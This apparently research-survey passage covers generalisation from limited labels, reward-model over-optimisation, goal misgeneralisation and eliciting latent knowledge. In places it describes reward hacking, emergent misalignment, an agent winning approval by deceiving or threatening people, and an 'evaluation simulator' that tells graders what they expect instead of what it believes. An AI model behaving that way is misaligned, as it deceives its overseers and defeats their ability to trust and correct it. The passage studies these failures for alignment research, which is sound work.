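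There may also be no number of labels at which the idealised learner chooses the intended rule. This would happen in the example if the shortcut had an excess cost of 0.65 instead of 0.7. The rule would then have a lower cost than the shortcut only from 36,000 labels, when the watermark method would already have a lower cost than both.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could act as regularisation. This would be hard to use deliberately, because finding the right amount of data requires images that separate the digit's shape from the other features, and anyone who has such images could add them to the training set instead.

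The window has an upper end only because the intended rule gets some labels wrong and something else in the image predicts those labels. If the digit's shape had predicted every label, a more complicated method would have had no errors to correct and could not have overtaken it. Random mistakes wouldn't give a more complicated method an advantage either, since no feature would predict them on new images. The risk comes from mistakes that follow a pattern in the input, like those of the labeller who marks every number ending in 1 as prime, because each additional label then increases the advantage of learning the mistake.

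## A few labels on top of a pretrained model

Almost every network discussed so far started from random weights. Someone with only a few labels would usually start from a pretrained model instead, such as a language model trained to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on their task. Fine-tuning on the labels may then only need to select a function that the model can already compute, rather than build one from nothing.

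A program that judged from scratch whether a sentence is polite would need a vocabulary, a grammar and many facts about how people talk to bosses, waiters and friends. A language model has probably learned most of this already, because the politeness of a message helps to predict the reply. Given the model, a description of the function could be as short as the question "is this sentence polite?", or as the address of one internal feature that tracks politeness. The conditional description length of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it when the model is already available.

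This can save many labels. Suppose someone could read any of a million features off the model, so that naming one takes 20 bits. By the same counting argument as for short networks, 175 randomly chosen labels are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that any feature matching them all has an error rate below 10% on new sentences from the same source. A function with a million-bit description would need about 6.6 million labels for the same guarantee. Several features may still match the labels. If every polite sentence in the sample is also formal, then "polite" and "formal" both fit, and a warm thank-you in slang is a distinguishing input.

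### Eliciting a function or teaching one

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. Much as Marty and colleagues did, they measure how many bits about the task the model absorbs. They take the prequential code length of the training labels and subtract the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new labels. If 100 training labels took 40 bits to encode, and the finished model needs 0.1 bits for each new label, the model has absorbed 40 − 10 = 30 bits. Random labels give about 0 bits, because they don't help to predict any others.

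Their toy examples suggest why eliciting can take so few labels. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable kinds of answer, such as "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may show which kind the developer wants. Teaching takes more labels. If a task involves 100 concepts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes 519 examples on average to see them all.

Donoway and colleagues also argue that a single label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule, which is true in rare cases. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input, a "yes" label removes 10 bits, but a learner should expect that label only once in 1,024 tries. Averaged over the possible answers, a yes-or-no label can't remove more than one bit. A label that is a whole written answer can remove far more.

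A model's score before fine-tuning doesn't show whether it already has a capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved copies of an OLMo language model from different points in its training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. After the same further training with correct rewards, one copy's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%.

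### How small the change can be

Researchers can estimate how much information fine-tuning adds by restricting how it can change the model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random map turned into changes to all the weights. The model reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Among models pretrained for the same number of steps, larger ones tended to need fewer adjustable numbers.

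In 2021, Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + AB. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest version, where A has one column and B has one row, has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Applying this version across a whole Llama model with eight billion weights still means training about three million numbers.

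Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further by fixing a few random directions of change and sharing the same few trained numbers across layers. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. The model solved 91% of the held-out problems with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and 95% with 120.

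It is less clear how much of this was a gain, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in this experiment but as 88.2% in its results on harder problems, a figure taken from another group. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six sets of maths problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every weight raised it to 55.2%.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, so given the original model and the code that applies the update, the new function can be described in at most 208 bits, up to a constant. There are 2²⁰⁸ possible updates, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them shows, with 99% confidence, that accuracy on new problems from the same source is at most about 10 percentage points below accuracy on the 7,500 training problems.

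The guarantee fails if those problems were used to produce the original model. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples, since Qwen needed only about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama to reach the same performance.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse with such small updates, scoring 83% when training changed 13 numbers and 84% when it changed 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes the model store irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Their results cover only mathematics.

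*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for concealed behaviours by training only a random fraction of a model's weights towards a behaviour. It then compares how well the model learns the behaviour with the results for similar models that probably don't already have it.

### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on copies of a single labelled problem. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 answers, and training made those that ended in the labelled number more likely. With the best choice of problem, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

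One problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its label is 12.8, although the exact answer is closer to 12.7. Before this training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, yet accuracy on other problems kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. By step 1,860, the model's written reasoning on the sail problem was multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to new problems were still readable, and it got 74% of MATH-500 right.

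The label "12.8" contains at most 14 bits, if each of its four characters could be any digit or a decimal point. The model can't have learned algebra, geometry and number theory from it, though it improved at all three. Wang and colleagues ranked the candidate problems after a training run that used all 1,209 labels, so the choice of problem also added information, but picking one of 1,209 takes only about 10 bits. The choice also mattered less than one might expect, since 12 of the 14 single problems they report raised accuracy by at least 28 points.

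They then changed what they rewarded on the sail problem:

| Training signal | Best MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the original label | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model can learn to give | 57.0% |
| Reward for a huge wrong number that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only an incentive for more varied output | 63.4% |

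The four runs with rewards also included the incentive for varied output. By itself, that incentive produced about 27 of the 39 points gained with the original label, so the label accounts for about 11 or 12. Rewarding the wrong answer 4 was worse than giving no reward. The trained models' scores are all slightly inflated because each is the highest reached at any point in training. Even a run with every part of the loss switched off reached 39.8%.

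Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement came from formatting. In one of their examples, the untrained model keeps repeating a word and never states an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, rising from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem and to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems.

### Rewards that contain no answers

Random rewards sometimes improve a model too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

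One explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random and wrong rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. It adds that Qwen's starting score was probably too low because the prompt format didn't suit it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such rewards activate memorised answers.

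Shao and colleagues suspected instead that the gains arise because the training method caps how far one step can change the probability of an answer, which favours behaviours the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the model, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

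Mao and colleagues used computer-generated problems, so memorised test problems can't explain their results. They drew each reward independently of the answer and proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are right. A copy of OLMo-2 from the end of its main pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3 points. Another copy, which had just begun a further stage of training on selected, task-focused data, started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

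This effect varied widely across twelve copies from that later stage. The average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. Picking the best of 32 runs requires the correct answers, so that result contains up to five bits of information that the rewards didn't supply. Even so, the instruction seems to have provided much of the guidance one would normally credit to the labels. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of writing out answers it could already find.

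An improvement after training on a few labels is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the labels. To find out whether it did, researchers need to compare the improvement with that from training with random or missing rewards.

### Easy labels and hard questions

Developers often have labels only for easy questions, or labels from a person or model less capable than the one they are training. They hope the trained model will still answer hard questions correctly (easy-to-hard generalisation) or outperform its labeller (weak-to-strong generalisation). If the pretrained model already has a function that computes the correct answer to both easy and hard questions, a few easy labels might be enough to select it.

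The evidence is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped on the larger problems, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find violations of easy coding rules and tested them on hard ones. Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B worse and a small Llama model slightly better. According to the paper, a later stage of training on preferences between answers encouraged generalisation.

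*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less the more the test questions differed in difficulty from the training questions, whether they were easier or harder. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models with feedback from a teacher model. Models trained on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than models trained on a mixture. If easy labels selected "the correct answer", and the model could already compute it at every level, the gap in difficulty shouldn't matter. So either the models couldn't already compute the correct answer at every level, or the labels selected something narrower.

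Weak labels can also be wrong. One easy source of them is the model's own most frequent answer to each question. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question and found that very frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. The mistakes in such labels are therefore spread unevenly across the questions.

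The earlier formula for switching between rules suggests what an idealised learner would do with a weak labeller. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and that, given the model, "what this labeller would answer" takes 200 more bits to describe than "the correct answer". Encoding the labels with the correct-answer rule takes about 0.47 extra bits per label, so imitating the labeller gives a shorter total description after about 430 labels. With fewer labels, the learner predicts the correct answers. If imitation is instead the shorter function, the learner imitates the labeller regardless of the number of labels.

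### Narrow training with broad effects

A few labels can also select an unintended function. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on code with security flaws could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning can change the model's reply to "I feel bored", even though the code doesn't determine what that reply should be.

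Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model's state before fine-tuning could predict which replies would change. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights on narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, and had other language models score their replies to test questions for harmlessness from 0 to 100. They also recorded the original model's activations, the numbers inside the network, while it read each question. A simple statistical model predicted the scores from these activations, explaining 22% to 52% of the variation between questions.

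The model's behaviour on unlabelled questions depends partly on how it already represents them, which is a little like filling in from nearby examples. When a test question's activations overlapped more with those of the training questions, fine-tuning tended to shift both in more similar directions, although the strength of this relationship varied a great deal with the layer and the method of measurement. Much of the variation in scores remained unexplained, and different training data gave different patterns.

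Zhang and colleagues also looked for a solution that fitted the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They tried different learning-rate schedules, which control how the step size changes during training. When they tested on 24 questions, one run could have a lower training loss than another and still score up to 19 points higher on harmlessness. That gap shrank to about 4 points at most when they used 200 or more questions, so the apparent exceptions were probably noise.

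The search covered one model and one dataset and varied only the schedule, so all the runs may have ended at much the same solution. The search doesn't rule out a better one. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one confined to the narrow topic. The fact that "give bad advice" is a shorter description than "give bad advice about money only" doesn't by itself explain this finding, because ease of training and description length are different measures.

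### Short given which model?

A small update limits only the learned function's conditional description length, which is its length given the pretrained weights. The Qwen model's 7.6 billion weights take up about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each, and the 208-bit update is useless without them. The function that the update selects might use a small part of what the weights encode or nearly all of it, so its description from scratch could be short or extremely long.

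The pretrained model serves as the programming language here, and pretraining fixes that language before the labels arrive. Any learned concept that a goal could refer to, such as "polite" or "harmful", may have a short description in one model and a long one in another.

We also can't tell from the size of an update which function it selects. The 13 trained parameters could have made the Qwen model reason more accurately or just write longer answers. To find out which, we would need to test the model on problems where longer answers don't help.

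## Reward functions and goals learned from incomplete signals

Developers could reward the mathematics models in the last section for matching a known answer. A letter of complaint or a piece of advice has no known answer to match, so developers rely on scores from a reward model trained on people's judgements of a limited set of answers. The reward model's errors on other answers matter more than a classifier's errors would. People using a cat detector don't look for photographs it gets wrong, but training a system on a reward model pushes it towards whatever answers score highly, including those that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

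### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a fine-tuned language model. Developers add a linear layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, the score r, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes. People then see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

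P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training lowers the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the first answer a 73% chance. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose that answer and 1.31 if the person chose the other.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change it. A comparison also doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is. If a reward model already puts every labelled pair in the right order, multiplying all its scores by 10 lowers the loss without changing any ranking. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit the labels, and they differ even in the scores they give to the labelled answers.

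A much larger gap is that the comparisons cover almost none of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 pieces, and 300,000 comparisons cover at most 600,000 of them. How the reward model scores the rest depends on its inductive bias and pretraining. It can do well on new comparisons of the same kind, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that it must also be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will reach.

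### Small average error, large loss

Suppose 99% of a system's answers to a request have a true quality of 0.6, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true quality of 0.2 but score 0.7. The average squared error is only 0.0025, and a random test of 50 answers has a 60% chance of containing none of the overrated ones.

The system can instead write N answers and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. A single answer has an average quality of about 0.6. With N = 100, the system returns an overrated answer 63% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.35. With N = 500, the figures are 99% and 0.20. The reward model is the same throughout, and its average error on the system's ordinary answers stays low.

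Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε² be the average squared error on ordinary answers, and let C measure how rarely the system produces the good answers it is competing with. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in true quality is at most

C/N + √N·ε

The first term shrinks with a larger sample because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because it is also more likely to include an overrated one. For some reward models, the loss provably grows like √N·ε. In the worst case, overrated answers have a probability of about 1/N and the reward model overrates them by about √N·ε, which keeps the average squared error at ε².

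A reward model with a small average error can still work if its errors fall on answers that would never be selected. But we can't tell from the average error where the errors fall. The earlier guarantee for a random test set doesn't apply to the selected answers, because selecting for high scores changes the distribution.

Training the system on the scores has a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The untrained system gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a misleading feature. If that feature is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

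Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original system. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure.

| Pressure (1/λ) | Probability of the rare answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
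|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

True quality rises at first because the reward is correctly higher for the first answer than for the second. Quality then falls while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

The learned objective in this example is the true quality plus an extra term, so it takes longer to write down than the intended objective. This kind of failure can therefore occur without a preference for simple functions.

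### How much more labels help

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons and also provided the measure of true quality. As training moved the system away from its starting point, quality rose and then fell. The researchers didn't find a clear law for how this pattern depends on the number of comparisons.

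Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied that dependence in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion weights. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new requests, each with 8,192 candidate answers, and recorded the largest improvement at any N.

That improvement grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, almost as much, so it is more certain that the growth was slow than that it followed √(log M) exactly. If improvement is proportional to √(log M), doubling the improvement achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

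Their theory explains the slowness by comparing optimisation to picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the theory the labels carry no information about any other answer. The same curve fits real reward models, even though they do generalise to other answers.

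Aouad and colleagues chose the best N by looking at the gold scores, so a developer without access to true quality would have to guess when to stop. They also haven't tested the law with human judgements or with a system that trains on the scores.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in best-of-N selection. This evidence doesn't show whether the learned reward functions were simpler than the gold one. The earlier counting argument implies that a reward model trained on 300,000 yes-or-no comparisons can be described in at most about 300,000 bits, given the training procedure and the answers being compared. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding description length for the gold model.

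### How many bits a safe reward function needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward function must contain about people's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best plan. Under their assumptions, the reward function must contain at least

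D / p bits

Here p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how much better a safe result is than the result of maximising an arbitrary reward. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or at least 2.3 million yes-or-no comparisons.

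The division by p reflects the need for contingency plans. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward function has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be available.

The theorem's main assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. This makes people's preferences resemble the random table of 20-bit strings, which no short program can reproduce. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that the number of bits may stay just as large, but they still treat the groups as independent. If people's preferences follow patterns that a pretrained model already contains, far fewer bits might be enough. The theorem shows what happens when nothing generalises between groups, but does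 not establish how closely real preferences resemble that case.

### Running past the coin

Researchers have to infer an agent's learned objective from its behaviour. The agent mentioned earlier that ignored the moved coin played CoinRun, a platform game built to measure generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original game, in which the agent starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, the level ends after at most 1,000 time steps, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

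*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the original experiment. The coin was always next to the right-hand wall in training and in a random reachable place in the tests. The agents kept the skills they needed to get through a level, but generally used them to reach the wall rather than the coin.

The researchers also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. The failure became less common as the share of these levels rose, and a share of 2% was enough to prevent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level. The agent also learned to collect coins in the first four-fifths, although "search the last fifth" would have earned the same reward in training. Here the network's inductive bias favoured the intended goal once the labels had ruled out "go to the wall".

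Many people explain the original failure by saying that "go right" is simpler than "get the coin". This claim seems to rest on intuition, since the reported results compare behaviour and not description lengths, weight norms or the share of weight settings that produce each policy. Both goals take only a few words to state, and describing a goal isn't the same as describing a policy that achieves it. The earlier experiments with random networks do make one argument for the claim plausible. Going right requires no information about where the coin is, so a network can leave more of its weights free, and more settings of the weights produce that behaviour.

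### Learning to leave some trees

*Goal Misgeneralization* also describes an agent on a grid that is rewarded for chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the agent does best in the long run by keeping seven or eight alive. Training never stops, and the reward stays the same.

The researchers plotted how the agent's tendency to chop trees varied with the number remaining. Early in training, the tendency hardly depended on that number. Later, the agent chopped only when more than six trees remained. They repeated the run 256 times and found a similar sequence.

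Complexity is easier to see here than in CoinRun. The early policy is nearly a flat line, while the later one has a step, whose position the network also has to learn. The agent learned the simpler policy first, if we measure complexity by the number of pieces in the curve. But this measures the complexity of the policy, not of the agent's goal. The early agent may have had the goal "chop trees now", or it may have had the intended goal but been unable yet to predict that trees would run out. Both would lead to much the same chopping.

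### When ordinary training learns the proxy

In CoinRun, a few levels with a moved coin can change what an agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how few such levels are enough and tested a way to make better use of them. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can perform perfectly on a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", while missing much of the true reward.

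Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. An agent that always follows the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 of average reward. If training can stop within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this agent, even if the agent fails on every distinguishing level after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, which is 0.01 in this example. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

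To see what training does find, they built three mazes on 15 by 15 grids, in which the agent is a mouse:

- In the first, the mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys are useless.

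They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner and key mazes learned the proxy goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The complexity of the proxy goals might explain this difference. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are equally short descriptions, while "go to the corner" doesn't require finding an object. A simpler proxy should need more counterexamples, as the switching-point formula for shortcuts also predicts. But the mazes differ in other ways, and nobody measured the complexity of the three proxy goals for these networks, so this is only a hint.

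### Choosing levels by regret

The regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so a procedure that looks for high-regret levels will find those that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, without anyone having to name the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst possible regret within ε of its minimum, the agent is within ε of the best possible average reward on any mixture of the levels. This holds even if deployment contains only levels that were rare in training.

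One of the two practical versions tested keeps a store of levels on which the agent has had high regret and trains on them again. The other also makes small changes to stored levels. In the corner maze, every version learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest version worked in all three mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

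That version used a separate program to solve each maze and calculate the best possible reward. Without the program, the method has to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's best attempt so far. In the key maze, the agent rarely opened all the chests by chance, so the estimates were too low, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the approach assumes developers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Both assumptions hold in a maze. The second is doubtful when people supply the labels, because their judgments may be least accurate on unusual inputs. Storing and repeating training levels also can't help if none of them are distinguishing. In this case, the method that edits levels succeeded only when its edits could create distinguishing ones.

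### Having a goal and behaving as if

An agent can often reach the intended goal without having learned to pursue it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, after the coin had been moved, a retrained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way. The small improvement may come from avoiding monsters and lava, and the retrained agent kept moving to the right after passing a coin.

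Several mechanisms could also explain why the agent goes to the end of the level. It might press right whenever no obstacle is near, recognise the wall and plan a route to it, or predict where rewards occur and expect one at the wall. All three would score the same in the original training, but they would differ if the level ended on the left, or if the only route to the wall began with a long detour to the left. If an agent finds new routes to the same place, we have better reason to say that the place is its goal.

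Some agents don't fit any single goal well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took agents trained in the corner maze and moved the cheese to 122 positions without changing the walls. Agents reached the cheese at more of those positions when they were trained with better methods or on more levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner. An agent that reaches the cheese at only some positions isn't simply pursuing the cheese or the corner.

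Evidence from inside the network could support a stronger claim than behaviour alone. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of their addition network to show which mechanism produced its answers. A similar test here would change the agent's internal record of where the coin is and check whether the agent changes course. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the claim that the agent behaves as if it wants to reach the wall.

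### Finding inputs on which the candidates disagree

The most direct remedy is to label an input on which the candidate functions disagree. In the three-bit table, labelling 001, 010 and 101 would leave only one of the eight functions. For the same reason, asking people to compare answers on which two reward models disagree may help more than asking them to compare more answers of the usual kind.

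This works only as far as someone can find, create and correctly label such inputs. Comparing two reward models won't reveal an error they share. Some distinguishing situations may also be too dangerous to create for training in a real environment, or may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Keeping several hypotheses

A developer can also keep several functions that fit the labels and trust a high score only if all of them give one. This is a form of pessimism. In the example with overrated answers, a second reward model that correctly scored them at 0.2 would stop best-of-N from choosing them. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

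Deciding which hypotheses to keep is difficult. If a system kept all eight functions from the three-bit table, they would disagree on every unlabelled input, so it could never act outside its training data. It has to discard some functions, and an inductive bias will determine which. If the remaining functions come from the same training method, they may all be wrong in the same way.

Huang and colleagues get a pessimistic rule from a single reward model by limiting how much the system can raise the probability of answers it rarely gave before. Their guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The best setting for the limit depends on the reward model's error and on how well the system's ordinary answers cover the good ones, and a developer may not know either. The rule also misses some excellent answers because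 they are unusual.

### How long to keep correcting

Feedback can also continue while the system is in use. The tree-chopping agent improved because the rewards kept coming after its early strategy had begun to fail. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from people's reactions as it works, so that the designer wouldn't have to specify everything at the start. They leave the question of when this would prevent catastrophe to future work. Retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that the benefit shrinks with each round.

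More feedback also has a drawback when it contains mistakes. Continued training brings an agent's goals closer to whatever the reward measures. If the reward is people's approval, a sufficiently capable agent might learn to get approval by deceiving or threatening them. Stopping training earlier could preserve a better goal that the agent learned first, such as being helpful.

But stopping early makes the agent's final goal depend on the order in which it learned things, and perhaps on the random seed. If it learned the bad goal first, it keeps that goal. The agent must also apply a half-formed concept such as "helpful" to situations that no label covered. People can do this by consulting their own reactions and revising what they mean by the word, but an agent whose goals no longer change might apply one association of the word and ignore the rest.

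People disagree about how bad this would be. Current language models often make sensible moral judgements about odd invented cases, which suggests they have learned more than a few surface associations. Sceptics reply that human writing is full of such cases, so models' success on them is weak evidence of how they would handle situations nobody has yet imagined.

One compromise would be to learn from feedback only when the evidence behind it is good. One theory of human compassion describes a roughly similar process, in which people learn to recognise others' feelings from those who are present and don't unlearn this when they think about people who are absent. For an artificial agent, someone would have to build a rule for deciding which feedback to trust. That rule would also need to be right in unusual cases, for which labels are scarce.

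## Whether simplicity favours the intended objective

When other objectives fit the labels as well as the intended one does, the network's inductive bias determines which it learns. A bias towards simple functions would favour the intended objective if that were the simplest one that fits. There are arguments that it isn't, both for systems that answer questions and for systems that pursue goals.

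### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI weather reporter to illustrate the problem of getting honest answers. The system receives a question along with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station. The developers see the same measurements, so they can reward correct answers about them. They might also ask whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make a good guess, but the developers can't check it.

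A variable is latent for anyone who can't observe it directly. A system may know more than its developers about such a variable because it has more data, or because it draws better conclusions from the same data. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same raw laser measurements as the drone but be unable to read any shapes in them. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe.

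Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what it observes. If the system puts the chance of sunshine at 60%, the honest answer to "Was it sunny?" is "yes", even if the day was overcast. A truthful answer is a correct one. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, his call is still honest when they mislead him, but it isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question.

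This suggests rewarding true answers, but a grader can only reward the answers he or she believes are true. A system could earn the same rewards by predicting the grader's verdict, and Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the system knows this but the grader doesn't. An honest system would estimate the wind from the other measurements, while an evaluation simulator would answer "no wind". If the grader always had the same evidence as the system and reasoned equally well, the two systems would always give the same answer.

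### What the impossibility theorem rules out

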